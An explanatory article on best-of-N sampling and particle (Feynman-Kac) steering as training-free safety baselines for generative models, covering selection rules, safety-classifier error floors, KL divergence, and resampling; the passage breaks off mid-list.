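# Best-of-N sampling and particle steering as training-free safety baselines, and how to compare them on cost and quality

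## What are best-of-N and particle steering baselines for?

Best-of-N sampling and particle steering are two ways to get safer outputs from a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, without changing the model. Best-of-N draws several complete outputs and keeps one that a separate scoring model rates well. Particle steering builds several partial outputs in parallel, scores them along the way, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Researchers often use these two as baselines for new safety methods of this kind, to show how much of an improvement simpler methods could have achieved.

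Both methods rely on chance. A generative model (the generator, from here on) assigns a probability to every possible output, and the software around it draws one at random, so a prompt that yields an unsafe answer once may yield a safe one on the next draw. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each with different random seeds. Another language model labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unaltered, the label changed for 12.6% to 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model.

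Those figures err in both directions. Five draws can miss rare replies, since one that turns up 5% of the time will be absent from about 77% of sets of five. But 5% to 12% of prompts changed label even at temperature 0, where a model should give the same reply each time, and some of those changes came from inconsistent labelling. Still, most prompts got the same label every time, and where that label is compliance, drawing again helps little.

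### Two kinds of generator

Virtually all language models in commercial use are autoregressive, according to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). They write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

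Once the model has produced a token, it normally cannot go back and change it.

Diffusion models, which first succeeded with images, start from noise and remove it over many steps. For text, the usual version starts with a row of blanks. At each step, the network predicts a probability distribution over words for every position at once, and the sampler fills in some of the blanks. More steps tend to produce better text but take longer. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) examined this trade-off across eight such models. Some are hybrids that produce blocks of text in order and use diffusion within each block.

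Particle steering depends on the state of a half-finished output. Halfway through generation, an autoregressive model has a complete opening and nothing after it, while a diffusion model has a draft with many gaps and a guess at the complete text. An ordinary scorer can rate that guess. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) builds its version of particle steering on this property.

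### What a safety classifier does

The scorer in both baselines is usually a safety classifier. A typical one is Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a language model that takes a list of forbidden categories, with descriptions, followed by a conversation. It outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories that the text violates. The probability of that first word provides a numerical score. Adding a threshold turns the scorer into a safety filter, which passes or rejects each output.

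Filters make false positives (rejecting harmless text) and false negatives (passing harmful text). F1, a common summary of both, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged text that is harmful) and recall (the share of harmful text that is flagged). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports an average F1 across seven English benchmarks of model responses of 70.7 out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 83.7 for the team's own 4-billion-parameter model. Part of the error comes from disagreement over what counts as unsafe. The Qwen classifier has a middle label, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On user prompts, switching the 4-billion-parameter model from strict to loose raised its F1 from 68.3 to 80.7 on one benchmark and lowered it from 90.8 to 76.3 on another.

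A classifier can also score a respectable F1 while judging the prompt and largely ignoring the answer, which is a serious fault in best-of-N. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that the first version of its model had this fault. The model scored an average F1 of 72.8 on six standard benchmarks, but it handled only 13.9% of matched pairs correctly, where each pair gives the same prompt one safe and one unsafe answer. Almost 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so training did little to make it use the rest of the answer. Because all the candidates in best-of-N answer the same prompt, a classifier with this fault would give them nearly the same score, leaving almost no basis for choosing between them. Further training on answers written to expose the fault raised the F1 to 83.6.

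Partial text is even harder to classify. The opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", an example from Lenin and colleagues, might lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A classifier that acts immediately will stop some harmless answers, but waiting for more text lets some harmful ones get further. Best-of-N avoids this problem by waiting until the text is complete.

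### What "training-free" means

A training-free method changes how a system produces or chooses outputs without changing the generator's weights, the numbers learned during training. This excludes fine-tuning the generator, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer.

A training-free method leaves the generator unchanged, but it may rely on other trained components, such as a safety classifier. Singhal and colleagues describe several ways of scoring unfinished outputs. Some use an off-the-shelf scorer, while one requires training a new scorer on noisy data. All of them count as training-free because the generator stays fixed, so the label doesn't show whether a scorer had to be trained. A training-free method may also need data and tuning. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026)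 describes the Safety-Aware Denoiser as training-free, but the method needs a collection of known unsafe texts (500 to 1,000 were enough in the paper's tests) and a choice of how strongly to intervene and at which steps. Training-free methods can also take a lot of compute to run. Best-of-N with N = 100, for example, generates 100 answers for each one it returns.

### Two targets

"Make the outputs safer" can have at least two mathematical meanings, and papers do not always specify which one applies. Below, p(x) is the probability that the generator produces output x.

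One target keeps the generator's behaviour and deletes whatever fails the filter. Let b(x) be 1 if x passes and 0 if it fails, and let Z be the total probability of all passing outputs. The safe conditional distribution is

s(x) = p(x) · b(x) / Z

Outputs that fail the filter get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities, so an acceptable answer that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. "Safe" means only that the output passed the filter, so unsafe outputs that the filter misses can still get through.

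The other target uses the score itself, r(x), and shifts probability smoothly towards higher scores. The tilted distribution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z′

where Z′ makes the probabilities add up to one and λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and a very large λ puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring outputs. Notation varies: Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write r(x)/β, so a small β in their formula is a large λ here.

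Either target moves the generator away from where it started, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution q and the original p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

summed over all outputs. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as q puts weight on outputs that p rarely produces. A low KL is no guarantee of good text, but it does limit how much of the generator's ordinary behaviour a safety method can have disturbed.

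Each target solves a different optimisation problem involving KL divergence from the generator. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) show in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that the safe conditional distribution has the smallest divergence of any distribution that never produces a failing output, and that this divergence is exactly −log Z. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that the tilted distribution uniquely maximises the average score minus 1/λ times the divergence.

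A toy example with invented probabilities and scores shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the generator has only four possible replies. The scorer rates each reply's safety from 0 to 1, and the filter passes any reply that scores 0.5 or more.

| Reply | Score | Generator | Safe conditional | Tilted, λ = 1 | Tilted, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
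| Short warning | 0.8 | 50% | 62.5% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Detailed explanation | 0.6 | 20% | 25.0% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| Refusal | 1.0 | 10% | 12.5% | 13.8% | 31.9% |
| Recipe for a toxic gas | 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |
| KL from the generator | | 0 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The safe conditional distribution removes the recipe and leaves the other three replies in their old ratio of 5 to 2 to 1. The gentle tilt barely changes the generator's distribution, but the recipe keeps more than half its probability. The strong tilt nearly eliminates the recipe but also triples the refusals. The detailed explanation passed the filter and may be the most useful reply, yet it loses more than half its share because it scored 0.6 and the refusal scored 1.0. With a larger λ, almost all replies would be refusals. If the scorer returned only 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the tilt would not favor refusals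 over other safe replies, and the tilted distribution would approach the safe conditional one as λ grew.

In principle, there is a simple way to sample from the safe conditional distribution, which is to draw complete outputs until one passes and return that one. Kim and colleagues show that this procedure matches the target distribution exactly. It takes 1/Z draws on average, which is 1.25 in the toy case and 1,000 if one output in a thousand passes.

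Building the constraint into the generator is much harder. Ordinary fine-tuning never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero. Blocking forbidden tokens as they come up enforces a simple ban, but it distorts the relative probabilities of the allowed texts. Suppose 90% of the texts that begin a certain way go on to use a banned word. The safe conditional distribution makes that opening much rarer, whereas blocking the word when it comes up leaves the opening as common as before and forces all of its continuations into the remaining 10%. Kim and colleagues also prove, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that for some generators and filters no practical autoregressive model can match the safe conditional distribution. They conclude that a strict guarantee needs some work during generation, however the model was trained.

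Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of target from the choice of procedure for reaching it. This helps when reading comparisons, since a method can do badly because its target was wrong (for example, it led to too many refusals) or because it had too few samples to get near a good target.

### What the baselines show

Beating the unmodified generator on unsafe rate, the share of final outputs that an independent judge labels unsafe, is a weak test of a new method. Anyone with the same generator and a scorer could draw several outputs and keep the best. If that works equally well, the new method needs an advantage in speed or text quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers often report best-of-N alongside methods that train the model, for much the same reason.

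The results of Singhal and colleagues show how a best-of-N baseline can change the apparent benefit of particle steering. They scored images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 on GenEval, a test of how faithfully an image follows its prompt. A single draw scored 0.510, best-of-N with four draws scored 0.617, and particle steering with four particles scored 0.629. Generating four images and picking the best one therefore achieved about nine-tenths of steering's gain over a single draw.

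Best-of-N came into language modelling through work on human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, drawing between 8 and 512 summaries of a text, scoring them with a model trained on people's comparisons, and keeping the one with the highest score. Particle methods are older and come from statistics and signal processing, where they were used to estimate something hidden and moving, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. Neil Gordon and colleagues published an influential version in 1993, and the name "sequential Monte Carlo" dates from 1998. When these methods are used to steer a generative model, a partial text or image replaces the aircraft's estimated position, and a scorer replaces the radar that supplies the measurements.

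Despite these separate histories, the two baselines belong on one spectrum, from scoring only at the end to scoring at every step. In the framework of Singhal and colleagues, a function called a potential turns the scores at each step into weights, and the sampler copies or drops particles according to those weights. If the potential equals 1 at every step but the last, all particles count the same until they are complete, and the scores affect only the final choice. This is importance sampling, a close relative of best-of-N that picks an output at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of taking the top one. Between the two ends of the spectrum, the sampler intervenes only at some steps, such as five times in the 100-step image runs and 50 times in the text runs. Scoring earlier saves the computation needed to finish drafts that are going wrong, but it relies more on scores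 for unfinished drafts, which are the least reliable.

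## How does best-of-N with a safety filter work?

In papers, "best-of-N" refers to several procedures that differ in how they choose an output, when they stop sampling, and what they return if every sample is bad. As a result, they return different text and use different amounts of compute.

### Three selection rules

The standard version, highest-score selection, works like this:

1. Draw N outputs for the prompt.
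2. Score each one.
3. Return the output with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

First-pass sampling needs only a filter that passes or rejects:

1. Draw one output and run the filter on it.
2. If it passes, return it and stop.
3. If it fails, go back to step 1, up to a limit of N draws.

Filter-then-rank adds a second scorer, for quality:

1. Draw N outputs.
2. Discard those that fail the safety filter.
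3. Return whichever remaining output the quality scorer rates highest.

The terminology varies between sources. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls first-pass sampling "rejection sampling", while *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls it "rewind-and-repeat". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "rejection sampling" to mean drawing and scoring outputs and then fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring ones, which is not training-free.

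Both filter-based rules were in use before the current interest in them as baselines. *SlugBot* (2019) describes a dialogue system that threw out any candidate response with explicit content and ranked the rest by confidence. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used first-pass sampling to generate story continuations in which no one gets hurt.

The choice of rule strongly affects the output. In the cleaning-products example, the refusal has the highest safety score, followed by the short warning and the detailed explanation, and only the toxic-gas recipe fails the filter. For filter-then-rank, we assume that the quality scorer prefers the explanation to the warning and the warning to the refusal. Each rule may use up to eight draws and returns a recipe if all eight are recipes.

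| Reply | Single draw | First pass | Highest score | Filter, then rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 50% | 62.5% | 43.0% | 16.8% |
| Detailed explanation | 20% | 25.0% | 0.07% | 83.2% |
| Refusal | 10% | 12.5% | 57.0% | 0.006% |
| Recipe for a toxic gas | 20% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The highest-score column follows from a formula by Beirami and colleagues. The probability of returning a given output is F^N − G^N, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that output and G is the probability that it scores lower. For the refusal, F is 1, G is 0.9 and N is 8, so the probability is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

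All three rules almost eliminate the recipe, so a table of unsafe rates would not distinguish them. But highest-score selection turns more than half of the replies into refusals, and filter-then-rank returns the detailed explanation more than four times as often as the generator does. Only first-pass sampling stays close to the safe conditional distribution. If a paper reports "best-of-8" without giving the rule, readers can't tell which of the three it used.

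When the scorer returns only "pass" or "fail", highest-score selection picks at random among the passing draws, which gives the same distribution as first-pass sampling with the same limit. However, it uses eight draws on every prompt, while first-pass sampling in this example needs 1.25 on average.

### When no draw passes

First-pass sampling and filter-then-rank both need a rule for prompts where every draw fails. The system can return a fixed refusal, pass the request to a person, or return the draw that failed by the smallest margin. Highest-score selection implicitly takes the last option, since it returns the highest-scoring draw even when every draw is bad.

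The fallback, which is what the system does when no sample passes the filter, belongs in any description of the method because it determines whether a hard prompt adds to the unsafe rate or the refusal rate. It can also affect quality scores. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 100 attempts per prompt, and if none passed, they counted a loss for the filtered system when comparing writing quality.

### The unsafe rate with a perfect filter

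Let p be the probability that a single draw for a given prompt is unsafe. The draws are independent, so all N are unsafe with probability p^N. A perfect filter finds a safe output whenever there is one, so best-of-N fails only when all N draws are unsafe. For p = 0.42 and N = 8, the probability of failure is about 0.1%.

That 0.1% is the unsafe rate if the system falls back to the least bad draw. If it refuses instead, the unsafe rate is zero and 0.1% is the rate of forced refusals.

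Researchers use the same arithmetic on mathematics and coding benchmarks to report the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. A proof checker or a thorough set of tests can come close to a perfect filter for those tasks, but no safety classifier comes that close for safety.

### Filter errors set a floor

Suppose the filter catches a share s of unsafe draws and wrongly rejects a share f of safe ones. A draw is unsafe and passes with probability p(1 − s). It is safe and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The sum of the two is the pass probability, a, and the unsafe share of everything that passes is

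p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p = 0.42, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the numerator is 0.042 and the denominator is 0.593, which gives about 7%. Most people would call this classifier good, but the result is about seventy times the figure for a perfect filter.

N does not appear in the formula because more draws raise the chance that at least one output passes the filter without changing the proportion of unsafe outputs among those that pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) similarly argue that resampling code until it passes unit tests cannot reduce the probability of a false positive, and so cannot raise accuracy above a ceiling, however large the compute budget.

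Sampling until one output passes the filter takes 1/a draws on average, which is 1.7 here. Drawing a fixed batch of eight takes nearly five times as many generations and, with a pass/fail filter, ends up at the same 7%.

If the system refuses when nothing passes, extra draws increase the number of unsafe answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for the chance that a system with an imperfect filter submits a correct answer. If we substitute "unsafe" for "correct", the chance of an unsafe answer is the floor above multiplied by the probability that at least one draw passes, 1 − (1 − a)^N, which grows with N. The table applies the formula to the same filter on two kinds of prompt.

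| Unsafe share of draws | Draws allowed | Unsafe answer | Safe answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1 | 4.2% | 55.1% | 40.7% |
| 42% | 8 | 7.1% | 92.8% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 85.8% |
| 95% | 8 | 47.2% | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| 95% | no limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

On the 42% prompt, the extra draws are worthwhile because they turn many refusals into safe answers. On the 95% prompt, two thirds of the answers gained are unsafe. Whether to keep drawing depends on how bad an unsafe answer is compared with a refusal. Stroebl and colleagues found that when they penalized false positives in coding, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

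#### Stricter thresholds and finer scores

The floor on the rate of unsafe outputs applies to a fixed threshold. A stricter threshold can lower it, because the outputs that pass are usually safer, but it requires more draws. Ziegler and colleagues used a very strict threshold, rejecting any continuation to which their classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. Their final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples in a test set of about 100,000, and rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, about 1 passing output in 37,000 would be injurious, compared with about 1 in 41 before filtering. Human raters preferred the filtered text to unfiltered text 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

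Two misses give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, and the test set contained ordinary stories. Contractors who tried to fool that classifier, using a tool that suggested word substitutions, took 26 minutes on average to find a failure. The values of s and f depend on the prompts and outputs used to measure them, and they get worse when someone is trying to beat the filter.

A filter's error rates also change with the generator. Iyengar compared 17 code-writing models on a benchmark whose original tests are less thorough than a later, extended set. The original tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. For scorers with an adjustable threshold, the effect vanished once Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator. A filter's published error rates therefore poorly predict its floor on a new model.

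Choosing the highest-scoring of N draws with a finely graded score works like a filter whose threshold rises with N, so it can reach a lower unsafe rate than any fixed threshold can. For N = 2, Dorner and colleagues show that the unsafe rate depends only on p, the probability that a single draw is unsafe, and on the probability that a random safe draw outscores a random unsafe one. If p is 0.42 and the second probability is 0.9, the unsafe rate falls to 22.5%, compared with 17.6% for a perfect scorer.

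For very large N, the filter's effect depends only on how many times likelier a safe draw is than an unsafe one to get one of the very highest scores. If this ratio is 50, the unsafe rate in the example approaches 1.4%. If it is 1, the scorer can't separate safe from unsafe draws at the top of its range, and the rate returns to 42%, whatever it was at smaller N. Dorner and colleagues prove that first-pass sampling reaches the same limit as its threshold rises.

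First-pass sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, provided that a higher score always means a better chance of being right. In tests on mathematics problems, with a small Qwen model writing answers and larger models scoring them, first-pass sampling was ahead at low budgets, and the gap closed as budgets grew.

The same work shows that a baseline's results at small N may not extrapolate to larger N. On one problem, scorers with almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 differed widely with more draws. Small-N results depend on how a scorer handles mediocre outputs, while large-N results depend on how it handles the outputs it ranks highest, and the first does not determine the second.

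### Why averaging over prompts gives the wrong answer

The p^N formula applies to a single prompt. Benchmarks report an average over many prompts, and using that average as p can give a result that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

If 30% of a benchmark's prompts produce unsafe output 95% of the time and the other 70% do so 19% of the time, the average unsafe rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.19, or about 0.42. After eight draws with a perfect filter, the easy prompts almost always have a safe output, but each hard prompt has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of having none. The overall failure rate is therefore about 0.3 × 66%, or 20%, while calculating it from the average rate gives 0.42⁸, or about 0.1%.

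The error always goes in the same direction. Because p^N is convex in p, the average of p^N over prompts is at least the N-th power of the average p. The two are equal only if every prompt is equally hard.

In Larsen's test of repeated requests, most harmful prompts got the same label on all five draws, which suggests that real prompts differ a lot in how likely they are to get a given label. Mathematics benchmarks show the same pattern. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from one such benchmark on 27% of tries. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. At the measured per-problem rates, ten tries would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

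Assuming that every prompt has the same unsafe rate also underestimates the average number of draws. With a perfect filter and a uniform unsafe rate of 42%, first-pass sampling takes 1.7 draws on average. On the mixed benchmark, it takes 2.9 with a limit of eight draws and 6.9 with no limit, because each hard prompt then needs 20 draws on average. If a prompt never produces a safe output, an unlimited sampler never stops.

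Hard prompts get more draws, so they supply a disproportionate share of the proposals. This also explains why the filters of Ziegler and colleagues rejected 50–60% of the continuations proposed during first-pass sampling but only about 25% of random examples. In the mixed benchmark, a perfect filter would reject 42% of draws if each prompt got one, and 72% of the draws made during sampling.

On the mixed benchmark, the system uses the imperfect filter (s = 0.9, f = 0.05), draws up to eight answers, and refuses if none passes. This gives 16% unsafe answers and 9% refusals, while the averaged calculation predicts 7% unsafe answers and 0.1% refusals. If the system returns a failed draw instead of refusing, the unsafe rate is 25%.

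Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the same filter accuracy on every prompt. Iyengar found that a third of one model's wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If a filter often misses some type of harmful answer, s is low on prompts that tend to elicit that type.

Polling more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On those mathematics problems, using the majority of nine votes instead of a single vote raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. On a set of hard science questions, the same change added 4.8 percentage points of accuracy with 64 draws. Iyengar's estimate of that gain, based on judge accuracy averaged over all questions, was 10 points.

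To forecast accurately, a researcher has to estimate p separately for each prompt, apply the formula to each estimate, and then average the results. Five or ten draws per prompt are too few for this. A prompt that is always unsafe will produce ten unsafe draws in a row, but a prompt that is unsafe 95% of the time will also do so 60% of the time. No value of N will produce a safe draw from the first prompt, while 100 draws from the second will include at least one safe draw more than 99% of the time.

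### How far the output moves from the generator

For the KL divergence between highest-score selection and the generator, researchers long quoted the formula

log N − (N − 1)/N

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. At N = 8 the formula gives 1.2 nats.

The KL divergence between best-of-N and the generator can be derived by ranking outputs by score. Let u be the share of the generator's draws that score below a given output. If no two outputs tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. For the best of N draws, u has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over the selected outputs. This equals log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

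Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not the exact value as earlier papers had claimed. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better output nearly every time, and the true divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

The bound is close to the true divergence when every output is so improbable that N draws rarely include a repeat, as with long answers. It is loose when a few outputs dominate, as when a model often gives the same stock refusal. Beirami and colleagues saw a clear gap by about N = 20 on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" Tied scores also loosen the bound. For example, with the pass/fail filter above and p = 0.42, the true divergence at N = 8 is about 0.52 nats, less than half the bound.

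If the sampler instead keeps drawing until an output passes the filter, the divergence is the −log Z of Kim and colleagues, which for a perfect filter is −log P(safe). This depends on the prompt, not on N. It is 0.54 nats for a prompt with 58% safe outputs and 3.0 nats for one with 5%.

Comparing the two formulas shows that a fixed N can move the output too far on easier prompts and not far enough on harder ones. On the easier prompt, highest-score selection with N = 8 can move the output more than twice as far as safety requires, and the excess favors whatever else the scorer rates highly. In the cleaning-products example it favored refusals, and the divergence was 0.92 nats, compared with 0.22 for first-pass sampling. On the harder prompt, reliable safety requires 3.0 nats, but N = 8 allows at most 1.2. The bound does not reach 3.0 until N = 54, and even then all the draws are unsafe about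 6% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues nevertheless find that, for the same divergence, highest-score selection has a higher win rate than first-pass sampling and is close to the best that any method can do. The win rate is the chance that the selected output outscores a fresh draw from the generator. For the same compute, first-pass sampling raises the score more, which agrees with Dorner and colleagues. The win rate rises with every increase in score, even when the score is already well above the threshold. Those extra increases matter little for a safety filter, and they are harmful if the scorer ranks refusals above useful answers.

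The same paper gives a way to measure the divergence of first-pass sampling without knowing any probabilities. The divergence equals the average, over many runs, of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), where M is the number of the first draw that passes and the sum is zero when M is 1.

### Scorers that can reject every candidate

A safety classifier with a threshold can reject a whole batch. Many best-of-N systems instead use a reward model trained on pairs of answers where people marked the better one. Its scores compare answers with each other and have no natural zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If all the candidates are harmful, one of them still ranks first, and its score doesn't show that it is harmful.

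Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix this in the training data by letting the labeler reject all the answers offered. They set the score for rejecting everything at zero, so an answer's score estimates the log-odds that a labeler would choose it over rejecting everything. A positive score means the answer is "acceptable".

A zero point alone does not make best-of-N safe, because scores are noisy and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Rho and Lee tested this with a small Gemma model that was supposed to continue movie reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. As N increased from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected texts rose, but the number of unacceptable texts that the scorer approved also rose, from 104 to 210.

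Their remedy is a threshold that increases with N. They collect scores on hard prompts, where the generator almost never succeeds, and find the share F(0) that falls below zero. For N draws, they choose the threshold τ so that

F(τ)^N = F(0)

where F(τ) is the share of those scores below τ. The best of N draws on a hard prompt then has the same chance of getting through as a single draw had at zero. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 after 16 draws and 0.75 after 32. Drawing two batches of 16 under this rule cut the wrongly approved texts from 210 to 63, while average quality slipped from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test is a small one, with a synthetic notion of "acceptable", but the statistical problem it addresses is general and affects safety classifiers as well.

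Iyengar found a similar pattern in a test on agents that repair software. Filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A comparison that uses the same threshold at every N may therefore disadvantage some budgets.

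### Stopping early

With a pass/fail filter and no quality ranking, there is no reason to keep sampling after the first pass, because later draws cannot make the accepted output any safer. In a simulation on programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate as using the full budget and cost 5–25% less. The saving was small because most of those problems were too hard for any of the models, so the sampler usually ran to its limit.

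Deciding when to stop is harder with graded scores, because the next draw might score higher. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats sampling as a classic economics problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and stops when another box is no longer worth the fee. The paper argues that a fixed score threshold does not work as a stopping rule because reward scales differ so much between prompts. Its rule instead compares each draw with a benchmark estimated from the scores of responses to the same prompt.

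A relative standard is sensible for quality but risky for safety. It adapts to the prompt, so when nearly every output is harmful, it will accept one that is good only by comparison. A safety baseline that uses such a method also needs a separate, absolute filter.

Stopping early can protect the result as well as save compute. If safe outputs score higher on average but the scores of unsafe ones are more spread out, best-of-N selects unsafe outputs more often as N grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies the same problem with right and wrong answers and proposes a rule for when to stop. The rule can do harm if the right answers have the lower average and the wider spread, because more draws would have favored them. Applying the rule only when the two averages differ by at least one point still stopped sampling in 57% of the cases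 where more draws might favor wrong answers, and it reduced harmful reversals to 0.4% of cases.

All of these rules save draws by waiting for one result before requesting the next, so each failure makes the user wait for another full generation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) compromises by allowing at most two batches. The system draws and scores the first batch in parallel and requests a second only if the best score is low enough to justify the expected delay.

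## How does particle steering work?

Best-of-N compares drafts only once they are complete. Particle steering also compares them while they are being generated, in a cycle that repeats until all are finished. The number of drafts, or particles, usually stays the same throughout.

### One cycle

A cycle has four steps:

1. Extend every particle, for example by one token or one round of noise removal.
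2. Score every particle.
3. Turn the scores into weights.
4. Resample: draw a new set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so that a particle's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.

All the particles then have equal weight again, and the next cycle begins. Once they are complete, the sampler returns one of them.

Suppose four particles have safety scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampler uses the scores directly as weights. Dividing by their total of 2.0 gives selection probabilities of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. Over four draws, the first particle gets 1.8 copies on average and the last gets 0.4. Because the draws are random, the best particle is lost about 9% of the time (0.55⁴). Always keeping the top two would avoid this, but the mathematical guarantees depend on each particle getting copies in proportion to its weight on average, as random selection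 ensures.

Copies of a particle start out identical, so they help only if the generator then continues them differently. In flow matching, a relative of diffusion, the starting noise fully determines the output. Two copies would therefore stay identical to the end, and each round of resampling would permanently reduce the number of different outputs. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (Mark, Galustian and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the model's overall distribution the same. A language model at temperature 0 has the same problem, because two copies of an opening will normally get the same ending.

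### Effective sample size

When one particle has most of the weight, the others contribute little. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, calculated from weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to one:

ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²)

The effective sample size equals k, the number of particles, when all the weights are the same, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For the four particles above, it is 1 / (0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10²), or about 3.1.

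Sampling from the tilted distribution requires exponential weights, exp(λ × score). At λ = 10, the value Singhal and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the same four scores give weights of 95%, 4.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The effective sample size falls to about 1.1, and 81% of the time all four survivors are copies of the first particle. If the first particle's score was wrong, no alternatives remain in those cases. The final outputs may still differ, but they share every feature that was already fixed when the first particle was copied.

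Resampling too often reduces variety among the particles, so many samplers resample only when the weights have become uneven. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) resample when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as a third of the number of particles. With four particles the threshold is 1.33, so the first set of weights would not trigger resampling and the second would. If the sampler skips resampling, it multiplies each particle's current weight by its next one. In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues state the rule the other way round, skipping resampling when the effective sample size is below half the number of particles. This is probably a slip, since the sampler would then not resample the most uneven sets, but it could mislead anyone who reimplements the baseline from the text.

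Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. It returns to its maximum immediately after resampling, even if all four particles are copies of the same one. A high reported value therefore does not show that the particles are diverse.

### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues call their method Feynman-Kac steering, after a family of formulas about randomly moving particles whose weights change along the way. The steps count down from pure noise at step T to the finished output x₀ at step 0. At each step, the sampler resamples the k particles according to their weights, extends them, and computes new weights:

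weight = G_t · p(x_t | x_{t+1}) / τ(x_t | x_{t+1})

G_t is the potential, the function that turns scores into weights. The fraction is the generator's probability for the new step, p, divided by the probability with which the sampler proposed it, τ. If the generator alone extends the particles, p and τ are equal and the fraction is 1. If something else helps choose the next step, such as a gradient from the scorer, the fraction cancels the bias this introduces.

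The potentials must satisfy one condition. Multiplied together over all the steps, they must give

G_T · … · G₁ · G₀ = exp(λ · r(x₀))

where r(x₀) is the score of the finished output. The right-hand side is the factor by which the tilted distribution multiplies the generator's probability. Potentials spread that factor over the steps, and there are many ways to do so. Singhal and colleagues tested three, where r_t is the particle's score at step t:

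- The difference potential, exp(λ(r_t − r_{t+1})), depends on how much the score has changed since the last step.
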